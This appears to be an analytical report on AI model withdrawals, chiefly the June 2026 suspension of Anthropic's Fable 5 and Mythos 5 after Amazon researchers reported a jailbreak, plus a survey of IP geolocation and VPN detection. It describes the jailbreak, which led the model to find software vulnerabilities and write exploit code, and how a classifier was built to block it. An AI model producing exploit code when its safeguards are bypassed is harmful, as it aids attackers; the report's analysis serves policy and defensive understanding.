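| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 5 days | Detection 2 to 3 days, decision less than a day, rollback about 24 hours | Detection |
| o4-mini update, June 2025 | Less than a week before the rollback began | Automated monitoring raised the alarm | Unclear |
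| Grok on X, July 2025 | 16 hours by xAI's account | Update at 11 p.m., noticed in the morning, bot disabled at 3:13 p.m. | Probably detection |
| GPT-4o's return, August 2025 | About 5 days | Decision about a day, full return to paid users 4 more | Execution |
| Gemma in AI Studio, October 2025 | Hours from the senator's letter, but perhaps more than 2 months from the first false claims | Unclear when Google first knew | Detection or decision |
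| GPT-5.2's Extended setting, early 2026 | 25 days | No breakdown | Probably detection |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | 15 days from the announcement | OpenAI chose the notice period | Execution, on purpose |

xAI didn't say when staff first saw Grok's bad replies. If it was after the midpoint between the update and the shutdown, just after 7 a.m., detection took most of the 16 hours. Otherwise, staff spent most of that time investigating and deciding.

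In several of these cases, the company was slow to detect the problem because it had to work out from users' conversations that its model was misbehaving. A government order or a researcher's jailbreak report already describes the problem, so a company can skip most of that stage. It then has to decide whether the claim is right and how to respond, possibly within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

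## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. The White House heard about it on Thursday, June 11, 2026. By the next evening Anthropic had received a government order, and by about 10 p.m. both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline.

Anthropic, Amazon and at least one customer recorded that evening's events separately, so most of the timings are reliable to within a few minutes. The reasons for the order are harder to establish, because most public information about the talks between Anthropic and the government comes from unnamed people on one side or the other, who disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act.

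### Before the order

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic when it released the two models on Tuesday, June 9. A few weeks earlier, the government had approved a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

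Anthropic cut the company off soon after the government asked. The White House says it threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic acted without any such threat, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). This selective restriction was easy because it applied to one organization whose name both sides knew.

Anthropic was also in court with the government. It had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the administration had labeled it a "supply chain risk". A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the June order.

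### The clock on June 12

The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Anthropic announced the suspension in a status notice at 00:50 UTC on June 13 (8:50 p.m. on June 12 in Washington), according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's status notice followed at 01:26 UTC (9:26 p.m. in Washington), according to Pingoru (2026).

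The best evidence of when Fable 5 stopped responding comes from a customer, the software developer Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent the model a one-word greeting about once a minute. One request succeeded just before 9:58 p.m., and the next, at 9:59, failed.

| Eastern time, June 12 | Event | Time from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | The government asks Anthropic to remove the models within 90 minutes | 4 h 21 min before |
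| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out | 2 h 51 min before |
| 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min after |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min after |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's requests to Fable 5 begin to fail | 4 h 38 min after |

Anthropic therefore cut off this user a little over four and a half hours after the letter and nine hours after the first call. One log can't show whether everyone lost access at the same moment, but Axios also reported that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

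Anthropic's API kept responding to Willison's requests for 68 minutes after the company's status page announced that access had been suspended. Timing the withdrawal from the status page alone would therefore underestimate how long it took by more than an hour.

If Anthropic had made its decision by 8:50, carrying it out took at least 69 minutes. That is slow for a block at the gateway, since other companies' outages show that a settings change can spread worldwide in a minute or two. Anthropic may have been waiting for its cloud partners or releasing the change in stages, but it hasn't explained the delay. It spent the three and a half hours before 8:50 reading the letter, talking to the government and deciding what to do.

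The case can't settle whether Anthropic could have removed the models in 90 minutes. It spent the afternoon arguing that it shouldn't have to.

### What the order required

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

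Lawyers call this an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously do without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models, and to providing access to them, unprecedented.

US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any company incorporated elsewhere, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. This definition is slightly narrower than "any foreign national", the phrase in Anthropic's public statement. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so cutting off every customer was not enough to comply with it.

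Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. It could have applied for licenses, but by its own account it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Because it risked penalties for each foreign user it missed, it removed the models for everyone.

Lutnick may have wanted the letter to take the models offline. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called him that night after realizing that the letter effectively required this, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal. If that account is right, a good citizenship check would not have ended the dispute. Anthropic could have obeyed the letter while still serving Americans, and officials who wanted the models offline would have needed to use some other power.

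The letter's legal basis was doubtful. One of the rules Lutnick cited deals with military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review also questioned whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export at all. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

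### What users and their software received

Fable 5 became unavailable on Anthropic's own services, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. GitHub suspended it the same day across every Copilot product. All other Claude models stayed available because the letter covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

API requests for Fable 5 returned a "not found" error with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8 and a link to Anthropic's statement. Anthropic did not itself redirect the requests.

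Companies that had built on Fable 5 then had to adjust their products. Notion, which makes software for notes and office work, disabled the model at 11:04 p.m. and switched customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). Agents that still depended on Fable 5 may have failed during the 65 minutes between Willison's cut-off and the switch. Netlify posted its warning at 4:25 a.m., more than six hours after requests had begun to fail, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

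The withdrawal came late on a Friday evening in the United States, when few office workers were using the models. It was already Saturday morning in Tokyo. The same change at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday would have interrupted many more people at work.

### How Amazon's report reached the White House

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It also sold access to Anthropic's models through Bedrock and was one of the first companies to use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own software.

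Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing Fable 5 in the week of its release, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

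Other accounts describe Amazon's part differently. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

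Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, played down Jassy's call when he testified to a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Both versions could be true if the call drew officials' attention and their own tests then persuaded them. A US official told Axios that the government ran tests, but if officials first heard of the bypass on Thursday, they had at most about a day to test it before calling Anthropic with a deadline.

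### Two accounts of the cause

The bypass was simple. The researchers used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials anonymously gave the same account. One called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Another complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

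Anthropic had told the public at launch that no company could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. It says it did not think this one mattered. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. A source close to Anthropic said the company had never refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also says the government approved Fable 5's release in advance, although another source close to the company told Axios only that the government had not objected.

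These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that, before sending the letter, the government wanted the models fixed or removed, and nobody disputes that Anthropic kept them available. Anthropic spent the hours before the letter arguing that the bypass was unimportant. An official who believed it was dangerous could reasonably have taken this as a refusal, while Anthropic could sincerely have thought it was still discussing the evidence.

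The government and Anthropic differ more sharply over how much warning Anthropic had. An official said the government had talked with Anthropic for hours early on Friday, trying to get the model pulled. Anthropic's side says the 90-minute ultimatum was the first sign that the government saw a threat to national security. No record of the calls is public.

The evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. All eight models Anthropic listed could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Attackers could already download Kimi, so taking Fable 5 offline did not keep this ability from them.

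Outside security experts largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. On Sunday, June 14, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, and more than 100 others sent the government an open letter asking it to lift the order. They considered Mythos and similar models skilled at discovering software flaws and writing attacks on them, but "not uniquely good" at it, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The letter later had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

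All of these people had some stake in the matter. Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself and gave Moussouris the report, and many of the letter's signers work for companies that could use the models. Anthropic also described the bypass in milder terms at first, saying on June 12 only that the technique had identified vulnerabilities. It acknowledged the exploit code on June 30.

The government also had a better argument than the one Anthropic was answering. If weaker models can repeat a demonstration, that shows the demonstration was harmless, but the same trick could still be harmful on a harder target, where only a model as strong as Mythos 5 could succeed. An administration official made roughly this point to Axios, saying that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

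Anthropic replied that the bypass reached only into its safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Testing the technique on Fable 5, against targets that weaker models fail against, could settle this. The government may have run such a test, but the officials who spoke to reporters gave no example of an attack that only Fable 5 could have helped with.

Semafor reported that the government also acted because it suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that Semafor couldn't establish the basis for this suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

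Given what officials knew that Friday, stopping the models for a day or two while the government and Anthropic tested the bypass would have been defensible. The evidence that has come out since is much too thin to justify a 19-day suspension.

### What customers lost

Security teams had the strongest complaint, because many organizations with Mythos access were using it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI, and that the restriction shortened that time.

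Gloster also worried about how a ban on foreign nationals affects teams inside a company. Security and engineering teams include people from many countries. If only some members of a team may use a tool, the team either gives it up or gets around the rule in a way its managers can't see.

The suspension led to debate abroad about dependence on American AI. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet, and said that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. The suspension applied to US allies on the same terms as US adversaries, whom Anthropic was already trying to keep out.

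Nobody seems to have measured how much disruption the suspension caused. The public evidence consists of statements by people who were annoyed or alarmed, several of them politicians who were arguing for building AI in their own countries. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have come to rely on it for work that another model couldn't do. Removing a model that companies had used for a year would probably be far more disruptive.

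### The errors on Opus 4.8

Errors on Opus 4.8 rose briefly that evening, probably because it was the fallback model and traffic from the suspended models overloaded it. Anthropic posted its first notice of the errors at 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5.

However, the errors may have begun before users lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic usually posts a notice some time after errors begin. The delay was 25 minutes on June 6 and 14 minutes on June 8, according to its incident reports for the same model. With a similar delay, the errors on June 12 began between 9:38 and 9:49, when Fable 5 was still answering Willison. Users leaving Fable 5 could still have caused them if Anthropic had already cut off other people, or if many had switched when they saw the 8:50 announcement. A side effect of the change that engineers were making would explain the errors just as well.

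IsDown lists no Claude incidents for the weekend after June 12. On Tuesday, June 16, all the Sonnet and Opus models had error rates of around 10% for more than half an hour, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Opus 4.8 had three more incidents on June 17. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes one that began at 12:59 a.m. Eastern time, which is outside busy hours for American users.

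This number was not unusual for Anthropic. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* (2026) counted 266 incidents between April and the end of October 2026, more than one a day. Traffic shifting from Fable 5 may have contributed to some of the errors in June, but checking this would require hourly request figures for Opus 4.8 before and after the suspension, which Anthropic's incident reports don't include.

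### Nineteen days to restore

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

The eventual solution was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to target the behavior in Amazon's report. A US official told Axios that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic then made more. The finished classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also produces more false alarms.

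A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring might catch the attacker first. Anthropic also says the answers the model does give in these cases aren't detailed enough to help with an attack.

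Mythos 5 was the first to return. On June 26, two weeks after the order, Lutnick wrote that he had found appropriate safeguards in place and that Anthropic no longer needed a license to give the model to organizations listed in an attachment to his letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These were all US organizations, but the exemption included "their foreign national employees", as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes it. The government had in effect replaced a test of citizenship with a list of approved customers, so a French engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5 when an American at an unlisted one could not.

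The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own apps and API the next day and said the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible. Some followed within hours. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Bedrock on July 1, and GitHub announced its return to Copilot the same day, according to TraeAI's (2026) copy of the post. Notion closed its notice at 6:08 p.m. Eastern time.

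Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to set aside computing power for government research.

Anthropic carried out the suspension in four and a half hours, but it lasted about 100 times as long. Restoring Fable 5 took little of that time. Anthropic had kept control of the weights throughout, and it had the model running again about a day after the government gave permission. The rest of the time went on negotiating, building the classifier and getting officials to accept it.

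Many more people also had to agree to the return than to the suspension. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licenses. He said this letter had no interagency review. The return involved the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the White House science office, and the heads of several agencies approved the changes one by one.

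## Measurements of how well a user can be located from the network

If the June order had barred people in particular countries instead of foreign nationals, Anthropic could have started by estimating each user's location from the IP address attached to their requests. Websites already use this method, called IP geolocation, to enforce film licenses and gambling laws. Researchers have measured its accuracy, but mostly on devices that weren't hiding their location, so the error rates don't apply to people trying to appear to be somewhere else.

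### How companies build a location database

A phone number starts with a country code, but an IP address has no geography built into it. A service that wants a location has to look the address up in a database, usually one it buys. Huston (2025), in *Where are you?*, described how MaxMind, a large seller of these databases, puts one together:

1. MaxMind starts with the regional registries, the organizations that hand out blocks of addresses. Their records give a country for each holder.
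2. It adds geofeeds, which are files in which network operators list where they use their addresses.
3. It checks routing data, which shows which network is using each block. If that network operates in only one place, its addresses are probably there too.
4. It collects clues from measurements, such as how long a machine takes to reply and which route the traffic follows. The names of machines along the route often contain airport codes.
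5. It weighs these sources against each other, along with corrections that people send in, and settles on a location.

The registries' records are the weakest source. They give the country of the holder's head office rather than where it uses the addresses, according to *Geolocation and Starlink* (2025) by APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific. If a German company uses a block of addresses in Brazil, they will appear to be in Germany until a better source corrects the record.

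Geofeeds are more specific, though *A Format for Self-Published IP Geolocation Feeds* (Kline, Duleba and colleagues) deliberately limits the format to coarse locations. Operators can sign their files cryptographically, using a method from *Finding and Using Geofeed Data* (Bush, Candela and colleagues, 2024). The signature helps confirm who published the file, but not whether its locations are correct.

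Location records also go out of date. When a network in Asia sells a block of addresses to one in Europe, some databases still place the addresses in Asia weeks or months later, according to Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly's *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (2026). The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) held the workshop in December 2025. Dreibholz, Al-Selwi and colleagues (2020) found that databases tend to misplace addresses that move between networks or belong to networks that operate worldwide.

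Two databases can also give different locations for the same user because they locate different things. MaxMind tries to locate the person using the device. Akamai, which delivers web content from servers around the world, tries to locate the point where the traffic enters the public internet, so that it can pick a nearby server. A VPN user may be on a different continent from that point.

Looking up the location of an IP address takes almost no time, so a company that already has a location database could block a country about as quickly as it can change any other rule at its gateway. How well the block works depends on how accurate the database is and how many users hide their location.

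### Why the country is usually right

The broadest recent test, *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026), checked four databases (MaxMind's free version, IPinfo, IP2Location and DB-IP) against 37,302 observations of devices in 175 countries. About 16,000 came from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers and companies plug in around the world. The other 21,000 came from speed tests at 4,872 schools whose coordinates were on record with Giga, a United Nations project to connect schools to the internet.

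The median error was between 3 and 16 km on fixed connections such as home broadband, depending on the database, and between 179 and 207 km on mobile networks. The researchers also counted how often a database was wrong by more than 100 km.

| Continent | Observations placed more than 100 km from the device |
|---|---|
| Europe | 9–20% |
| Americas | 8–22% |
| Oceania | 43–46% |
| Asia | 53–61% |
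| Africa | 66–72% |

Despite these errors, each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. An internet provider usually serves a single country, so even the registry's crude record is often right about the country. The provider may move addresses between cities as customers come and go, but has much less reason to move them across a border. A 200 km error also gives the wrong country only if it crosses a border, as it always would in Luxembourg but never in the middle of Brazil.

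Asia had the fewest wrong-country results, even though more than half its locations were off by over 100 km. Most of the wrong-country results were in Europe and the Americas, and were typically mix-ups between neighbors such as Germany and France.

An error rate below 1% can still affect many people. If a service had 200 million users and its database put 0.5% of them in the wrong country, that would be a million people. Some would lose access they were entitled to, and others would keep access they should have lost.

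The real rate for an AI service could be higher, because Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place. This was sensible, since such an address has no single true location to check against, but it also removed many of the shared and VPN addresses that are hardest for a service to locate. Part of the gap between fixed and mobile networks may reflect differences between countries, because nearly all the mobile observations came from the schools, and Giga mostly covers poorer countries.

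Other figures for country accuracy are less useful. Participants at the IAB workshop estimated that geofeeds are right about the country more than 95% of the time, but Iyengar and colleagues recorded the estimate without checking it. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) reports that about 30% of the addresses it corrected, roughly 1,900, had been listed in the wrong country. The study selected addresses whose listed locations already looked inconsistent, so this is not a general error rate.

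The sellers publish their own accuracy figures and have an obvious interest in making them look good. MaxMind's *GeoIP® accuracy comparison for locations worldwide* reports that the company's paid database places 89% of addresses in Albania, 64% in Australia and 55% in Algeria within 50 km of their true location. Nabi and colleagues found that 51% of their observations fell outside the margin of error that MaxMind attaches to each location in its free database. Paying for a database may not improve accuracy much. IP2Location's commercial version had a median error of 17 km, compared with 19 km for its free one, and was no better than the free one on mobile networks.

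### What a delay can prove

Databases mostly repeat what somebody has recorded, but a delay measurement can test the record against physics. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and no signal in a cable can go faster. If one machine sends a message to another and times the reply, the signal has covered the distance twice:

*maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2*

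A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore came from a machine no more than 1,000 km away. If the measuring machine is in New York, the other one could be in Toronto but not in London, which is about 5,600 km away and can't reply in less than 56 milliseconds.

Measurements from several places narrow the area where a machine could be. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a machine that is within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark. For signals travelling at maximum speed, those distances correspond to round trips of 5, 5 and 8 milliseconds. The machine must be where circles drawn at those distances overlap, which is roughly over Belgium.

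Real signals are slower, because cables take detours and busy equipment delays traffic. For one of the machines Weinberg and colleagues used, even the fastest routes averaged only 93.5 km per millisecond. At that speed, a reply from 500 km away takes 10.7 milliseconds, and the formula places the machine somewhere within 1,070 km. That range includes the true location, but its radius is about twice the actual distance. Only a quick reply can rule out distant places, because a slow one could come from a distant machine or from a nearby one on a congested network.

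The calculation locates only the machine that replies. Suppose someone in Tokyo uses a VPN server in New York to reach an AI service in the same city. The VPN server replies in 1 millisecond, which correctly shows that the server is within 100 km of the service. The user is almost 11,000 km away, and the measurement would be the same if they were in Paris or Lima.

A service can do better by timing replies from the user's browser, because those have to travel the whole way from the user to the service. The Tokyo user's browser can't reply in less than about 108 milliseconds, with or without a VPN. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes a system that does this. The user first claims a location, for example by typing an address. Three servers surrounding that location then time their connections to the browser to check that it is inside the triangle they form.

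This could confirm that a user with a fast connection is nearby, but it can't show that a user with a slow one is far away. A company that required proof would therefore shut out honest users on poor connections. It would also let in anyone operating a computer inside the triangle by remote control, because the browser would be running there.

Delay checks work best when the computers being located run software that helps with the measurement. In a trial for *VerLoc* (2021), several thousand computers running the same software timed messages to each other, and the system located them with a median error of 60 km. That is usually accurate enough to check which country a computer is in, but an AI company can't expect users to install such software during an emergency.

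### VPN servers that are not where their sellers claim

Zachary Weinberg, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, began studying VPN locations after he visited a gambling website through a server that was supposedly in Saudi Arabia. He should have seen the Saudi government's blocking notice, but didn't because the server was in Germany, according to the university.

Weinberg and colleagues then tested 2,269 servers from seven VPN sellers, which claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. About 90% of the servers did not respond to ordinary timing requests, so the team sent traffic from a computer in Frankfurt through each server to machines in known places, and subtracted the travel time between Frankfurt and the server. They had already checked their method on 190 volunteers and paid helpers who gave their real locations.

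The team could confirm the advertised country for 989 servers (44%). Another 638 (28%) were definitely in a different country, and 401 of those were on a different continent. The remaining 642 were uncertain, often because the area the team calculated for a server crossed a border. Many of the misplaced servers were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as Germany and the Czech Republic.

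The databases missed most of this. MaxMind's agreed with at least 82% of each seller's claims. The delay measurements supported as little as 42% of a seller's claims, even with every uncertain case counted in the seller's favor. The researchers suspected that the sellers were influencing the databases but had no firm evidence. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) describes sellers using database entries to make a server appear to be in a country where they have no equipment.

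Newer figures come from IPinfo, which sells location data based on its own delay measurements and so benefits if people distrust other databases. Dowling, Martins and Donnini, in *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, tested 20 VPN sellers and about 150,000 addresses for the company. They found that 17 sellers had traffic coming out in a different country from the one advertised. Widely used databases had the wrong country in roughly 8,000 cases, about 5%. IPinfo's database used to have the same weakness, and in the 2018 study it agreed with at least 79% of the claims made by six of the seven sellers.

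In one of IPinfo's examples, a server that NordVPN listed in the Bahamas replied to a machine in Miami in 0.27 milliseconds. By the formula, the server was within 27 km of Miami, but the nearest Bahamian island is about 80 km away.

Catching false claims like this would do little to help an AI company keep foreign users out of an American service. Someone abroad who wants to appear to be in the United States will choose a VPN server there, where hosting is easy and the seller has no reason to fake the server's location. The database and the delay measurement will both correctly place the server in the United States, even though the user is elsewhere. Better measurements would mostly correct the recorded locations of people who had chosen to appear in places like the Bahamas.

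### One traveler, several locations

Many people appear to be in the wrong place without trying. For example, a French engineer who lives in Boston might be staying at a hotel in Tokyo. The engineer's laptop is on the hotel's Wi-Fi, so it appears to be in Japan. The engineer's phone is roaming on an American plan, and mobile companies often carry roaming traffic back to the home network, so the phone probably appears to be in the United States. If the engineer then connects the laptop to the employer's private network, its traffic may reach the internet through the company's London office, making the laptop appear to be in Britain.

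Phones on mobile networks are hard to locate even when their users aren't traveling. The networks have far more customers than addresses, so many phones share one address, and their traffic reaches the internet at a gateway that may be in another city. Nabi and colleagues found that about 70% of the address ranges on mobile networks covered devices more than 100 km apart. A database that gives one location for such a range is bound to be wrong for most of its devices, however good the database's sources are.

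Because mobile users often share addresses, a company that blocks one address because of one user may also cut off hundreds of other people on the same network.

Satellite links can make a user appear to be in the wrong country. Starlink's geofeed seems to list mostly the place where a customer signed up, according to Huston, and an aircraft keeps the same IP address for a whole flight. Many French customers reach the internet through Starlink equipment in Germany, Italy or the UK. In the *Lost in the Prefix* study, two databases placed 167 satellite observations from Fiji in the United States.

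The errors can be large enough to distort national statistics. APNIC estimates how many customers each internet provider has by placing online advertisements and looking up the IP addresses of the people who see them. In September 2025 this method gave Starlink about 6 million users in Yemen, more than half of the country's internet users. APNIC thought this extremely unlikely, since Starlink's share in neighboring Oman was 0.08%. Part of the excess may come from ships in the Red Sea and from people in nearby countries using equipment registered in Yemen. APNIC stopped relying on Starlink's location data for 20 countries and territories.

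Privacy relays, such as Apple's Private Relay, hide a user's own IP address from websites, but a country block can still work for some of their users. According to Iyengar and colleagues, some relays publish geofeeds that preserve the user's general location so that local content and legal restrictions still work. A company that blocked every such relay as if it were a VPN would shut out many people whose country it could have identified correctly.

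### What VPN detection catches and misses

Sellers of location data also label IP addresses that belong to VPNs. They can find them by subscribing to a VPN service, connecting to each of its servers and noting which addresses the traffic comes from, as IPinfo did for its study. An address may also belong to a VPN if it is in a data center, where few people browse the web, or if more people use it than could live in one household.

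These methods should catch much of the traffic from large commercial VPNs, whose addresses anyone can collect by paying for a subscription. They are weaker against addresses that came into use recently, private servers with few users, and relays on home connections. Traffic from a VPN server looks to a website like traffic from any other device in that place, so detection depends on already knowing something about the address.

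The error rate of VPN detectors is hard to measure because researchers would need a sample of VPN users that included those on unlisted addresses. Testing a detector only on known VPN addresses would overstate its accuracy.

Detecting a VPN also doesn't reveal where the user is, so the company has to decide whether to admit someone whose location it doesn't know. Huston's account of the workshop includes an estimate that 1.75 billion people, a third of all internet users, regularly use VPNs. The figure appears in the part about GeoComply, which sells location checks and benefits from concern about VPNs. Even if the true number were half that, blocking every VPN would shut out many people who live in permitted countries and use one for work or privacy.

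### End users behind a business customer

A website receives the IP address of the visitor's own connection or of a relay the visitor chose. Requests to an AI model often come from another company's server instead, so the company that serves the model receives neither address.

Suppose someone in Nairobi asks a question in a travel app made by a company in Berlin. The phone connects to the app's server in Virginia, which sends the question to Anthropic's API over its own connection. A geolocation database correctly places that second connection in Virginia. The phone's address reaches the travel company but not Anthropic.

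AWS receives requests made through Amazon Bedrock, so Anthropic doesn't even see the travel company's connection. With agents, there may be no user to locate, because a person can start a job in one country, close the laptop and fly to another while the agent keeps sending requests from a data center.

VPN detection doesn't solve this problem either. Traffic from a data center is suspicious on a consumer website but normal on an API. If Anthropic refused every request from a data center, it would cut off most businesses that build software on its models.

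The model provider could ask its customers to pass on each user's country. The IAB workshop heard a proposal to put a rough location, such as a city or region, in the header of a web request, which a trusted party could sign where a service needs proof. Without a signature, the provider would have to trust both the customer's honesty and the database the customer used. Customers would also have to rewrite their software first, which takes days or weeks.

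The model provider could instead require its customers to block the users. Customers have better information than the provider, since they receive the users' IP addresses and may have their billing details. But the restriction would not be complete until every customer had acted, and the provider would have trouble checking whether they all had.

### Other evidence of location

A company can also use what it knows about the account. The times in this table are engineering estimates that depend heavily on whether the company already collects the information.

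| Evidence | What it shows | Where it fails | How soon a company could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing country | The country of the card or billing address | Free accounts, and staff abroad whose employer pays | Within hours if it is on file |
| Phone number | The country or region whose numbering system the number belongs to | People who moved and kept their number | Within hours if it is on file, but days or weeks to collect from everyone |
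| App-store region | The country setting of the user's store account | Web and API users, and people who moved without changing the setting | When the app next opens, if it already reads the setting, or otherwise after an update |
| Device location | The position the device reports, often to within a few meters | Users who refuse permission, devices that report a false position, and servers | Seconds after the user agrees, but the app may need an update first |

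Billing country is probably the most useful of these signals in the first few hours. The company already has it for paying customers, and changing it takes more effort than switching on a VPN. It is better evidence of where someone lives or banks than of where they are that day, and for a business account it may show only where the customer's finance department is.

Phone numbers are an imprecise guide to a user's location. Numbers that start with +1 can be from the United States, Canada or much of the Caribbean, so the company has to check the area code as well. Someone can also keep a number for years after emigrating.

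App stores can stop offering an app in a particular country, but that mainly prevents new downloads. People who already have the app can usually keep using it unless the company also blocks their requests.

Device location is the only one of the four that directly estimates where the device is at that moment. Phones estimate their position from satellites, mobile masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks, and users have to give permission. Apps that make a phone report a false position have tens of millions of downloads, according to Huston. Services that need more certainty compare the reported position with other evidence, such as the IP address, the device's clock and the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks.

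Huston also points out that someone's location is usually worth more to the person hiding it than to the service trying to find it. A video site won't spend much to catch one viewer using a VPN. Large fines change that, and Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties in June, so it would have had good reason to pay for stronger checks, but they wouldn't have been ready in an evening. They also wouldn't have established citizenship, since the French engineer may well have an American card, phone number and app-store account.

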